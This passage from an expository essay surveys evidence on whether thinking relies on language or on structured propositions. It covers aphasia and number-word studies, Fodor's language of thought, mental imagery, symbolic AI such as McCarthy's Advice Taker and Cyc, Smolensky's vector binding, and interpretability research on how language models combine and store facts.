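Brain damage doesn't complicate the case of a woman known as Chelsea, who was deaf from birth and had no language until she got hearing aids at 32. On a standard test she completed every visual pattern, but solved only 20% of the items that required her to work out a relation. Baldo and colleagues point out that she did well on puzzles and block designs, so a general lack of schooling can't easily explain her scores. Lack of schooling could still explain some of them, since schools may teach people to handle abstract relations more than they teach jigsaw puzzles. Fedorenko and colleagues note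 that deaf children who grow up with little or no language still learn mathematics and causal reasoning, though some kinds of reasoning come late.

Experimenters can also interfere with healthy adults' use of language for a few minutes. In 1999 Linda Hermer-Vazquez, Elizabeth Spelke and Alla Katsnelson hid an object in a corner of a rectangular room with one blue wall, then turned participants around until they were disoriented. The room's shape narrowed the search to two opposite corners, and the blue wall showed which was right. Adults normally used both clues. When they had to repeat a recorded passage aloud as they heard it, a task called verbal shadowing, they searched the two corners about equally often. Clapping along to a rhythm did not have this effect. The researchers proposed that people need a phrase like "left of the blue wall" to combine a fact about shape with a fact about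 colour.

If that were right, people would use natural language to put propositions together. But in 2008 Kristin Ratliff and Nora Newcombe got the same result only when people didn't know in advance what they would have to do. With explicit instructions, people used the blue wall even while shadowing speech. A spatial task that involved no words interfered at least as much as the shadowing, and in a larger room neither task interfered. Five people with aphasia have also managed a task of this kind, though the researchers who tested them thought language probably assists it.

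The evidence from number is better. In 2008 Michael Frank, Daniel Everett, Evelina Fedorenko and Edward Gibson reported that the language of the Pirahã, a people of the Brazilian Amazon, has no word for any exact number, not even "one". Pirahã speakers could look at a row of objects and lay out another row with the same number. They made errors when the experimenter hid the first row, or dropped objects one at a time into a can. But in 2012 Caleb Everett and Keren Madora found errors with more than three objects even when nothing was hidden.

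Frank and his colleagues concluded that number words are a technology for keeping track of a quantity over time. A person who has counted seven nuts into a can needs to remember only "seven", not an image of seven nuts. This is about the clearest case of Good's economy in people, but it mostly saves working memory. A numeral would work as well as a word, since the men with aphasia calculated with numerals that they often couldn't name. Fedorenko and Gibson later argued that language isn't for thinking, which is compatible with the conclusion about number words.

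People also differ in how much they silently talk to themselves. In a 2024 study by Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan, people who reported little inner speech did worse at remembering words and judging rhymes. *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, a commentary on the study, disputes their claim that some people have no inner speech. Both tasks are about words, so the results provide little evidence about reasoning.

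### Fodor's language of thought

In his 1975 book *The Language of Thought*, Jerry Fodor proposed that people reason in a mental language, often called Mentalese, rather than in a natural language such as English.

On this theory, believing that the bridge is closed means having a mental sentence with that meaning in a part of the mind that treats its contents as true. Wanting it to be closed means having the same sentence in a part that treats its contents as goals. Thinking means operating on these sentences according to their form, much as the logic program derived that Ben has the car without knowing anything about cars.

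One of Fodor's arguments starts from how children learn words. To learn "dog", a child has to work out that the word applies to dogs, so she must already be able to represent dogs. She therefore needs some code before she has English. Fodor accepted the awkward consequence that people can't learn basic concepts, including most concepts that have their own word. Many critics rejected the argument for this reason, since it's hard to believe that anyone is born with the concept of a carburettor. Good would have had to reject it too, because he expected a neural net to learn the concept of a vehicle.

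Adams (2020) argues in *Global aphasia and the language of thought* that people who have lost almost all language supply the evidence Fodor lacked for a language of thought. Their cases rule out the idea that all thought is in English. But these people could be reasoning in pictures or in patterns of neural activity without sentence-like structure, and Fedorenko and colleagues list this as an open question.

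In *The Best Game in Town* (2023), Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum restated the hypothesis in a form that is easier to test. They list six properties that tend to occur together in a language of thought:

- It has separate parts, so that a change to one part can leave the rest alone.
- An item stays the same whatever role it fills, as Anna does whether she sells or buys.
- It applies predicates to things, as in "the wall is blue".
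- It has logical operators such as "not", "or" and "if".
- Its contents are available for many different inferences.
- It can represent abstract categories, not just how things look or sound.

A mental representation can have some language-like properties and not others, and the mind can also use other formats. Researchers look for these properties in vision, in quick unreflective judgments, and in infants and animals. Suppose an animal sees someone hide food in one of two cups, then sees that the first cup is empty, and goes to the second. It may have reasoned "first or second; not first; so second", using mental equivalents of "or" and "not". Or it may simply have avoided the empty cup. Experimenters have designed versions with more cups to separate these explanations, and the results vary with the species and the age of the child.

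This version of the hypothesis matters more for Good's prediction than the question about English does. If Quilty-Dunn and his colleagues are right, people combine propositions by their structure, in a code that isn't any natural language.

### Thinking in images

The best-known evidence against a purely sentence-like code is an experiment that Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler published in 1971. They showed eight people 1,600 pairs of line drawings of three-dimensional shapes made of cubes, and asked whether the two shapes were the same. In the matching pairs, one shape was a rotated version of the other. The time people took rose linearly with the angle between the shapes, from about one second with no rotation to over four seconds at 180 degrees, a rate of roughly 60 degrees a second. Rotations in depth took about as long as rotations in the plane of the picture.

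This is what one would expect if people turn a mental image until it lines up. It isn't what one would expect from a list of facts about each shape, because "rotated by 140 degrees" is no longer a sentence than "rotated by 40 degrees". (Hino and colleagues classify even mental rotation as partly linguistic, since half a turn is two quarter turns. The steady rise in time suggests that people don't do it in quarter turns.)

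Zenon Pylyshyn, Fodor's collaborator, replied that people know real objects take longer to turn further and may reproduce the delay when they imagine turning one, whatever code they use. A sentence-like description could also change in many small steps. In 1978 the psychologist John Anderson argued that response times alone can't show which format people use, because a theorist can always explain the same times with a different format by assuming different operations on it. Stephen Kosslyn, who defended images, and others later turned to brain scans, which show activity in visual areas when people form mental images. The Ivanova study is a reason for caution there too, since activity in an area doesn't show that the task requires it.

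Images can store some information more compactly than propositions can. A map of 20 towns needs only 40 coordinates, which are enough to work out all 190 distances between pairs of towns. Storing those distances as separate propositions would take 190 records, and each new town would add at least 20 more. But a map can't show that one of two bridges is closed without showing which, and it needs extra symbols to show a negation or a condition. A mind that used maps for places and something like sentences for the rest would need less storage than one that used either for everything.

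### Churchland's objection

Paul Churchland argued in a 1981 paper in the *Journal of Philosophy* that it is a mistake to model thought on sentences at all. People explain each other's behavior by beliefs and desires, which they describe using propositions. Churchland considered this a theory like any other, and a poor one. It explains little about sleep, mental illness, learning, or how someone catches a ball on the run, and he thought it had hardly improved since the ancient Greeks.

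He also thought it parochial to model all cognition on language, which he saw as a late and peripheral use of a much more general ability. Brains perceived and learned for hundreds of millions of years before any of them used language, and infants do so before they speak.

To challenge the assumption that thought must work like language, Churchland imagined engineers connecting one brain to another. The two halves of a brain already exchange information through about 200 million nerve fibres without using English. If a transmitter linked people's brains in the same way, he thought, they could learn to use it much as the two halves use those fibres. He asked readers to imagine the effect on hockey teams, ballet companies and research teams. Spoken language might fall out of use, and libraries would hold recordings of neural activity instead of books.

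The main reply is that explaining behavior by beliefs works too well to be simply false. In Fodor's 1987 example, a stranger phones and invites him to give a lecture in another state. If Fodor agrees to come on a certain flight, the stranger can predict where he will be days later and thousands of miles away, without knowing anything about his neurons. Nobody can make that prediction in any other way. Churchland could answer that Ptolemy's astronomy also made good predictions, and that beliefs explain how people keep appointments but not why they sleep or how they catch a ball, although a theory of belief never had to explain those things.

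The joined brains are also weaker evidence against propositions than they seem. Suppose one person's brain receives a state from another's that makes her take the ferry instead of the bridge. When she remembers that the ferry takes only cash, the same state makes her stop at a bank. The state can be true or false, and it combines with her other knowledge to produce new conclusions. It does what the proposition that the bridge is closed would do, even though neither brain put it into words. But Churchland may well be right that nothing guarantees the state has parts that correspond to "bridge" and "closed".

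### Human limits that a machine may not share

Even where using meanings or words does help people, it may help because of limits peculiar to people. The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated in 2001 that people can hold only about four items in mind at once. Speech is also slow. Christophe Coupé and colleagues calculated in 2019 that speakers of 17 languages convey about 39 bits a second on average, whether they talk quickly or slowly.

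| Limit on people | How meanings or words help | A machine's position |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory holds about four items | One word or idea stands for many details | A current model can take in a million tokens, at a cost in storage and computation |
| Wording fades in under a minute | People keep the meaning | A disk keeps exact text cheaply for years |
| Speech carries about 39 bits a second | Short, ambiguous phrases rely on the listener to fill gaps | Ordinary digital links carry billions of bits a second |
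| Nobody can copy a brain state | Language carries knowledge from one person to another | Identical machines can copy their weights and vectors |
| One lifetime of experience | Words pass on distinctions that other people worked out | Developers can train a model on trillions of tokens |

Sachs's listeners couldn't keep both the wording and the meaning, but a machine with a large disk can store both and look up the exact words when it needs them. Fedorenko and colleagues think language benefited our species most by letting people pass knowledge from one generation to the next. Machines that can copy what they have learned also have less need of language for this purpose, though they would still need it to communicate with people.

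Machines still face some pressure to economize because storage and computation cost money, which is why DeepSeek's engineers shrank V4-Pro's cache. But engineers can shrink a cache without turning anything into propositions, and they do not have to save resources the way evolution did. Lupyan and colleagues also warn against strict analogies between brains and language models, because the models learn from vastly more text than any person encounters and use far more power than a brain.

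A machine could share one benefit that humans get from language. The vocabulary of a language contains thousands of distinctions, such as the exact numbers, that are much easier to learn than to invent. Very few people could have invented number words, but nearly every child who hears them learns to count. A machine that learns from human language also acquires these distinctions without having to invent them, so it needs less training data, even if it has ample memory and reasons in some other code.

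## Reasoning with structured symbols

The oldest candidate for such a code is formal logic, with formulas such as sold(Anna, Ben, car). AI researchers spent decades trying to build general intelligence this way. They found that the reasoning can work well, but it takes a lot of resources to give a machine enough facts and get it to pick the right ones.

### Turing's store of propositions

Turing (1950) ended *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with a plan for building a machine that could pass for a person in conversation. He estimated that about sixty programmers could write its program by hand in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He thought it would be quicker to build a machine with the mind of a child and educate it.

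Rewards and punishments alone would be a poor way to teach a machine, because each one carries so little information. Turing remarked that a child would be very sore if he had to discover a poem by guessing and was hit for every wrong guess. He therefore wanted the teacher to give orders in a language, perhaps a symbolic one. This would reduce the amount of communication needed, which is also why Good wanted his machine's instructor to use ordinary language.

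Turing considered making the child machine as simple as possible, or building in a complete system of logic. With logic built in, definitions and propositions would take up most of the machine's memory. Each proposition would have a status, such as well-established fact, conjecture, proved theorem or statement by an authority, and the machine might hold some propositions without believing them. So it would record its attitude to each proposition as well as the proposition itself. Chalmers wants to know both of these things about current systems.

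Suppose the teacher says "Do your homework now". The machine files two well-established facts:

1. Teacher says "Do your homework now".
2. Everything that teacher says is true.

From these the machine derives the order "Do your homework now" and files that as well established too. Turing would build the machine so that any order with this status triggers the action, so it starts the homework. If it had filed the second proposition as a conjecture, it presumably would have done nothing.

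Turing also noticed that the rules of logic permit a very large number of steps at any moment. Choosing badly among them makes for what he called a "footling" reasoner, though it doesn't lead to false conclusions. He suggested giving the machine further propositions about when to use which rules, some of which the machine might produce itself. Choosing good steps turned out to be much harder than implementing the logic.

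### McCarthy's route to the airport

The American computer scientist John McCarthy designed a program along these lines, the Advice Taker, in *Programs with Common Sense* (1959). Users would improve the program by telling it facts, without rewriting its code. It would draw conclusions from formulas and carry out any conclusions that were orders.

McCarthy's example is a man who is sitting at his desk at home and wants to get to the airport. The program starts with these facts:

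- at(I, desk), at(desk, home), at(car, home)
- at(home, county), at(airport, county)
- walkable(home), drivable(county)
- want(at(I, airport))

It also has general rules. If *x* is at *y* and *y* is at *z*, then *x* is at *z*. A person can walk from where he is to any other place in the same walkable area. He can drive between two places in the same drivable area if the car is at the first place and he is at the car. After going somewhere, he is there. The program can then reason as follows:

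1. The desk and the car are both at home, home is walkable, and the man is at his desk. Therefore can(go(desk, car, walking)).
2. After that walk, at(I, car).
3. The car is at home, home and the airport are both in the county, and the county is drivable. So once the man is at the car, can(go(home, airport, driving)).
4. After that drive, at(I, airport), which is what he wants.
5. One more rule tells the program to start any sequence of actions that leads to something wanted. Therefore do(go(desk, car, walking)).

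Deriving the last formula makes the program act. Each step depends on both the parts and their order. If someone typed at(home, desk) for at(desk, home), the program could no longer show that the desk is in a walkable area, so the man would stay where he was.

McCarthy presented the paper at a conference in Teddington, where it was criticized by Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked with Carnap on the census language. In *Discussion of the Paper*, Bar-Hillel said it belonged in the Journal of Half-Baked Ideas, which Good had recently proposed. He objected that if "at" means "right next to", as it seems to for the man and his desk, then the first rule eventually puts everything right next to everything else. He also argued that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, since the man could call a taxi or cancel his flight, and that the example ignores time, although the best plan depends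 on when the flight leaves and how fast the car is.

Bar-Hillel's main objection was about relevance. A machine with common sense would have millions of facts in memory, and McCarthy hadn't explained how it would find the few that bear on getting to the airport. Bar-Hillel didn't think any program could sort all the facts in the universe into relevant and irrelevant ones for any given problem.

McCarthy replied that "at" was only a convenient label for the relation between a place and a larger place that contains it. He had meant the example to show what kinds of reasoning are involved, not to solve a practical problem. He had deliberately left out the fact that one can drive from his home to the airport. People don't memorise a fact like that for every pair of places they know, so giving it to the machine would have been cheating.

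The reply gives another example of how propositions with parts save storage. Storing a route for every pair among a hundred places would take 4,950 entries. A machine can instead store a hundred facts about where the places are, plus a few rules, and work out any route from those, though this takes extra computation each time it needs one.

McCarthy left the problem of finding the relevant facts for another paper. About forty years later, Lifschitz, McCain and colleagues revisited the objections in *Getting to the Airport*. They agreed with Bar-Hillel about "at", since a man at a desk is not inside it. They also agreed that a plan isn't a logical consequence of the problem, because several different plans might solve it.

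They also described a difficulty that emerged only after the conference, which researchers call the frame problem. McCarthy's premises don't guarantee that the car will still be at home once the man has walked to it. A reasoner needs to know what each action leaves unchanged, but that is nearly everything, which is too much to list. The usual solution is a rule that things stay as they are unless something causes them to change. This rule requires a logic in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion, which ordinary deduction doesn't allow.

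With these repairs, their program found the two-step plan in 0.08 seconds. But the researchers had chosen all its facts, including that a car is too big to fit beside a desk, which is why nobody can drive from the airport straight back to the desk. They admitted that AI researchers had about as little to say as in 1959 about how a machine could choose the relevant facts for itself.

### What Cyc cost

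In 1984 Doug Lenat started Cyc, a project to give a machine common sense by having people write it down. It was a response to two problems with large programs that Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) described in *CYC*: the programs failed in situations their builders hadn't foreseen, and they took too much labour to build.

Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives examples of the facts the team entered: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. Such facts rarely appear in print because readers already know them, yet readers rely on them constantly. They use this kind of knowledge to tell that the pen in "The pen is in the box" is for writing and the pen in "The box is in the pen" is an enclosure, since the grammar doesn't reveal the difference. Lenat concluded that machines couldn't learn from text until they had common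 sense. He planned to enter about a million facts and rules by hand, after which Cyc would be able to read and learn more for itself from the mid-1990s.

By 1995 the team had spent 100 person-years on about a million entries, or roughly five per hour of work. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, put the later totals at 2,000 person-years and tens of millions of entries. Turing expected his sixty programmers to finish in 3,000 person-years.

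Structured propositions greatly reduced the effort. To let Cyc infer that a moose is never a mouse, the team connected it to the standard biological classification and added one rule telling it to assume that two groups don't overlap unless one is part of the other. Writing a separate rule for each pair of the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing would have required about a hundred million rules.

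Structure also lets the machine show how it reached an answer. Suppose someone asks whether a person who sees her daughter take her first step is smiling. A program like Cyc can reason that daughters are children, that people love their children, that a first step is an achievement, and that people are happy and smile when someone they love achieves something. Each premise is usually but not always true, so the argument is strong but isn't a proof. Anyone who doubts the answer can inspect every step and find out where each premise came from.

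Cyc's designers wanted it to be able to represent anything people say to each other, such as "Ben believes that Anna wanted him to sell the car". Their first format, which listed the properties of each thing, handled such sentences awkwardly, so they moved to a much more expressive logic. A general theorem prover for that logic was so slow that the team switched it off after noticing that it had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row.

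They relied instead on specialised reasoners, of which Cyc had over 1,100 by 2023. Many keep their own copy of the same facts in a form suited to their task. For example, one works out in advance every consequence of relations that chain together, like McCarthy's "at". Cyc can then look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way without going through city, state, country and planet.

Cyc is a problem for the idea that a machine would save resources by using a single canonical form. Lenat and Marcus say the Cyc team fell into the trap of assuming that a single representation would be enough. Cyc stores the same proposition several times to save computation, and a more advanced machine might well do the same. Minsky (1990) had already argued in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* that really hard problems need several kinds of representation. He thought that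 logical systems were bad at the loose, approximate links between ideas that suggest what might be relevant, and that the neural networks of the time were bad at reasoning.

Cyc never started learning on its own, as Lenat had predicted it would. In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Liu counts 30 million rules at a cost of 200 million dollars and finds no evidence of general intelligence. Cycorp's secrecy makes this hard to judge from outside. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, a 2025 paper sympathetic to Cyc's aims, suggests that Cyc had little influence on AI research partly because it was a closed system. Lenat and Marcus thought that Cyc and language models could check each other's conclusions.

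Language models pick up a great deal of common sense from text without anyone entering it, so Lenat was wrong that a machine needs hand-entered knowledge before it can learn by reading. Cyc is good evidence against writing propositions by hand, but it doesn't rule out a machine that learns to use structured propositions from data.

### The systematicity argument

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thinking requires a language of thought with compositional structure, so any network able to think as people do would have to use structured symbols. They were criticizing connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple connected units, much like today's neural networks.

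Fodor and Pylyshyn argued from what they called systematicity, the fact that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is easy to explain if thoughts are structured symbols. Both thoughts would use the same three parts and the same way of combining them, so a mind that can form one has what it needs to form the other.

A simple network might have one unit for "John loves Mary" and a separate unit for "Mary loves John". An engineer could build it with only the first unit. Training could add the second, but the design doesn't explain why people always seem to end up understanding both sentences. Someone who learns a language from a phrasebook might know how to say that John loves Mary but not how to say the reverse, but nobody learns their native language that way.

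A connectionist could build a network whose states have parts and rules for combining them. Fodor and Pylyshyn would reply that such a network is just the hardware for a symbol system, as silicon chips are for a logic program. *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma: a network that doesn't explain systematicity is a poor theory of the mind, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought is not an alternative to the language of thought theory.

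The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa objected that symbols don't guarantee systematicity either. A programmer could easily write a logic program that accepts loves(John, Mary) and rejects loves(Mary, John). Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore still have to explain why the mind's rules apply to every name alike. His objection weakens their claim to have the only explanation, though systematicity is still much easier to get from a system with reusable parts than from one with a separate unit for each thought.

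### How vectors can carry structure

Paul Smolensky accepted that thoughts need structure but denied that structure needs separate symbols. In 1990, his *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* showed how to represent who does what to whom in ordinary vectors. The method gives one vector to each role in a sentence and another to whatever fills that role.

Here is a small example, with made-up numbers:

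- Fillers: John = (1, 2), Mary = (3, 1)
- Roles: lover = (1, 1), loved = (1, −1)

Adding the fillers gives (4, 3) whichever of them does the loving, so addition alone loses the structure. Smolensky first multiplies each entry of a filler by each entry of its role. For John as lover, this gives a matrix with the rows (1, 1) and (2, 2). For Mary as loved, it gives the rows (3, −3) and (1, −1). Adding the two matrices produces the representation of "John loves Mary", and swapping the fillers produces the other sentence:

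| Sentence | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | (4, −2) | (3, 1) |
| Mary loves John | (4, 2) | (3, −1) |

The first column, 4 and 3, is the same in both matrices because it is just John plus Mary. The second column records who loves whom.

A network can recover the lover in "John loves Mary" by multiplying each row of the matrix by the lover vector, entry by entry, and adding the results. The first row gives 4 − 2 = 2 and the second gives 3 + 1 = 4. Dividing both by 2, the squared length of the lover vector, gives (1, 2), which is John. The same calculation on the second matrix gives (3, 1), which is Mary.

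The calculation returns John alone because the two role vectors are at right angles. If "loved" were (1, 0), the same calculation would return John plus half of Mary. Better-chosen numbers for reading out the roles could correct this, unless the network had more roles than each role vector had entries.

Size is a more serious difficulty. If each filler is a vector of 1,000 numbers and each role a vector of ten, a simple sentence takes 10,000 numbers, more than V4-Pro's vector for a token contains. Making that sentence the filler of a role in a longer one, as in "Ben thinks that John loves Mary", takes 100,000. In the 1990s Tony Plate found a way to compress the product to the size of the original vectors, which saves storage but adds noise to whatever the network reads out.

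Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied to Smolensky in 1990. When a logic program uses the formula loves(John, Mary), the symbol for John is physically present, and the program's next step can depend on it. No entry in Smolensky's matrix is the symbol for John. Someone can calculate the symbol from the matrix, but Fodor and McLaughlin argued that a part which exists only in that sense can't cause anything, and so can't explain how people think.

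This reply seems too strong. In the example, changing the sign of the second column turns "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John". The same change reverses any other pair of fillers, including ones new to the network. The operation depends on the proposition's structure and has real effects, even though it never extracts a name.

Philosophers still disagree about whether such a network implements symbols or replaces them, and *The architecture of cognition rethinking Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity challenge* (2014) is a whole book on the question. Either answer is consistent with Good's prediction, since the machine would be operating on propositions with parts. It matters more whether the operations are exact. An exact rule works on any filler and at any length, while a learned approximation may fail on cases unlike those in its training. Smolensky chose his vectors by hand, so his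 method also doesn't establish whether a network would learn anything like it.

### Testing networks on new combinations

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this in 2018 with simple commands such as "jump twice and walk left", which a network had to translate into a sequence of actions. They used recurrent networks, which were the standard design for language before transformers. After training on a random 80% of about 20,000 commands, the best network translated nearly all the rest correctly.

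They then trained networks on "jump" by itself and on many longer commands with other verbs, such as "walk twice" and "run left". A person who knows what "walk twice" means and learns the word "jump" can immediately jump twice. The networks got only about 1% of the new "jump" commands right. Their success on the random split had depended on how closely the test commands resembled the training ones, as Fodor and Pylyshyn would have expected.

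In 2023 Lake and Baroni got a much better result by changing the training. They trained a small transformer on a very large number of short exercises, each with its own invented words and rules. Every exercise showed a few examples and asked for new combinations, so the network could do well only by combining parts. They tested the network and people on a task in which nonsense words stood for coloured circles and for ways of arranging them. People got about 80% right, and the network did about equally well and made some of the same kinds of mistake. GPT-4 got at most 58%.

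So a network can learn to be systematic without anyone building symbols into it. But Lake and Baroni's network still failed when the correct output was longer than any it had trained on, which suggests it had learned something less general than the rule. GPT-4 is also long out of date, so its score is little evidence of how current models would perform.

In 2023, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt studied how language models internally keep track of who has which property. Suppose a text says that Alice lives in Paris and Bob lives in Bangkok. Feng and Steinhardt found evidence that the model adds one marker to its vectors for both Alice and Paris, and a different marker to those for Bob and Bangkok. To answer a question about Alice, it retrieves the city with the matching marker. When they switched the markers, the model answered as if Alice lived in Bangkok. They found this mechanism in every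 sufficiently large model they tested from the Pythia and LLaMA families.

The markers aren't tied to particular names, so the model can use the same ones for people who weren't in its training data. In this way they are similar to Smolensky's roles. A transformer can add markers where Smolensky had to multiply, because it keeps a separate vector for each token instead of fitting a whole sentence into one.

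Later work suggests that this mechanism isn't exact. In 2025 Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger studied longer lists of facts like "Ann loves pie" in nine models. The models partly relied on where a pair came in the list, which worked near the beginning and end but became unreliable in the middle. To compensate, they also used the content of the pair, for example by going from "pie" to "Ann". A logic program finds the tenth fact on a list as reliably as the first, whereas these models combine several imperfect methods that usually give the right answer but can mix up pairs.

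### Combining facts from different places

Models can keep track of facts in a prompt more easily than they can combine facts learned at different times. Researchers test the second ability with two-hop questions, which require the model to find one fact and use it to look up another. They tell the model to answer without writing out any steps, so that it has to combine the facts internally.

In a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". They found activity inside the model representing Texas, which the prompt never mentions. When they replaced it with activity representing California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore used the intermediate fact that Dallas is in Texas, although the researchers also found a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin"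 that worked alongside this one.

Dallas and Austin often appear together in text, so a model could get the question right by association alone. In January 2026 Ryan Greenblatt published results on questions designed to make this less likely, such as which chemical element has an atomic number equal to the age at which a certain person died. Gemini 3 Pro got about 60% of two-hop questions and about a third of three-hop questions right. The older GPT-4 got only about 10% of two-hop questions right. None of the models did much better than chance on four-hop questions. Their successors may do better, but these models' accuracy dropped steeply with each extra hop, whereas a logic program can apply the same rule a fourth time as easily as the first.

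To avoid the problem of association, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans trained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts about fictional people, in work published in 2024 and revised in 2025. A model might learn from one document who someone's spouse was, and from another where the spouse was born. The models could answer questions about either fact, but when asked directly where the first person's spouse was born, they did no better than guessing.

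The models did much better when they could write down the spouse's name first, and also when both facts appeared in the same document. They could also combine an invented fact with a real one from their original training. So they have some ability to combine facts internally, and the complete failure may be partly due to the artificial way they learned the invented ones. Still, a person who knew both facts could combine them easily, and so could McCarthy's program.

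Training can improve this ability. In 2025 Yuekun Yao and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on questions with two, three and four hops. The models learned to answer them, but the training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, and the number of layers they needed grew linearly. Structured propositions are appealing partly because a rule learned once should apply everywhere, which reduces the training data needed, but these networks got very little of that benefit.

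The layers help to explain why. Eden Biran and colleagues studied questions such as who is married to the singer of "Imagine". In 2024 they reported that models first identify John Lennon in their early layers, then look up his wife in later ones. Sometimes the first step finishes too late, when the calculation has already passed the layers that could have supplied the second fact. By copying a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one, the researchers could correct up to 66% of the wrong answers, provided they chose the right layers. A logic program doesn't miss facts in this way, because it keeps them in a store that it can consult at any step.

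## How language models represent facts and meanings

A language model stores facts in its weights, mixed in with everything else it has learned. Researchers can therefore test Good's storage claim on working machines by checking whether a trained model stores a fact once or separately for each wording.

When a language model reads a sentence and its translation, its middle layers end up in similar states. But its recall of facts depends more on wording. A model that has learned a fact from one wording often can't produce it when the question is worded differently.

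### How researchers look inside

A probe is a small classifier that predicts one piece of information from a model's vectors. Suppose a researcher saves the vector a model produces at each person's name in thousands of biographies. She trains a probe on half of the people to predict where each person works, then tests it on the other half. If the probe does well, the vectors contain information about the person's employer, although the model may never use it.

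Feature dictionaries break vectors into parts that a person can label. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to imitate the language model's calculations using far more units, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. They label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, which let them identify Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin. The second network is only an approximation, and it leaves out how the model computes which earlier words to attend to. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

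To check whether a model uses what they have found with a probe or a dictionary, researchers change a vector while the model is running and see whether the output changes as expected. It did when they swapped Texas for California.

### Translations that meet in the middle layers

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the same unfinished sentence in English, French and Chinese, asking for the opposite of "small". Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" also worked in all three languages, and another swap changed only the language of the answer.

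So the model represented the operation, the word and the language separately enough for the researchers to recombine them. The recombination didn't work perfectly, since the synonym features took effect only at about four times their normal strength. Only 10 of the 27 features had enough influence to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three prompts.

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared several open models' vectors for 5,260 English sentences with their vectors for the Chinese translations. Translations had more similar vectors than unrelated sentences did, most clearly in the middle layers. The vector for "5+3" was also closer to the vector for "two plus six" than to vectors for expressions with a different value.

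Similar vectors might only mean that two texts are on the same topic. Wu and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test with sentences like "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake", each paired with a formula that says who sold what to whom. For 2,233 of these sentences, they made a false formula by swapping the two names. The true and false formulas contained the same words, so a machine that stored only links between words would fail this test. Most of the models placed the sentence closer to the true formula, though BLOOM, an older model, did little better than chance.

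The language a model favours in its intermediate layers seems to depend on its training data, and it isn't always English. Wu and colleagues applied a model's last step to vectors from earlier layers, which shows the token the model would favour if it stopped there. When Llama-3 read Chinese, its later middle layers favoured the English word for what came next over the Chinese one. But a model trained mostly on Chinese leaned towards Chinese when it read English, and BLOOM, which was trained on a more even mix of languages, leaned towards neither.

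Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained a 12-layer model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. Its middle layers still had the most features active in several languages. The measure counts the languages a feature is active in and ignores its meaning, so a feature for the end of a sentence would score as well as one for ferries. A four-layer model didn't show the pattern, and the models handled words like "the" largely separately in each language. The models did worse in Arabic, partly because the tokenizer often broke Arabic words into small fragments, which the first few layers had to put back together.

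Interventions suggest that the models use the representations that languages share. Wu and colleagues subtracted Llama-3's vector for "Bad" from its vector for "Good" and added the difference as the model continued Spanish and Chinese texts. The continuations became more positive, about as much as when the vectors came from Spanish or Chinese words.

These results closely resemble Good's regeneration. Different signals lead to similar internal states, and the model represents the language separately, much as a listener can remember that a voice was hoarse. But the states are only similar, so nothing in the model is a canonical form. The experiments also concern activations, where Chalmers places passing judgments, rather than the weights, which hold standing beliefs. A model could process two wordings the same way and still need to learn a fact separately from each.

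### Facts learned from one wording

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this with biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each six-sentence biography gave a birth date, home town, university, subject, employer and place of work. The researchers trained small models from scratch until the models could recite the biographies almost perfectly. They then trained the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

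| Biographies of each person in training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences in varied orders | 96.6% |

Changing the order of the sentences helped more than changing their wording, and probes showed why. When a model had seen only one biography of Anya Briar Forger, a probe trying to identify her employer did no better than guessing at her name, and became almost perfect only at the words just before the employer. The model had apparently learned to associate Meta with the combination of her birthday, home town and degree rather than with her name. Shuffling the sentences makes the name the only reliable clue. After five varied biographies, a probe could find all six facts soon after the name.

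When some people had several biographies, the model also got better at answering questions about people who had only one, so not every fact needs to appear in several biographies. The model seems to have learned a general way of associating facts with names.

A model that fails such a test may have stored the fact badly, or it may be unable to retrieve a fact it stored well. To distinguish these explanations, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of a small model in two stages. In the first stage, one copy learned the capitals of invented countries from statements such as "The capital of A is B". The other learned the same facts in five forms, including questions, commands and "Capital of A: B". In the second stage, both copies learned a thousand new capitals from statements alone.

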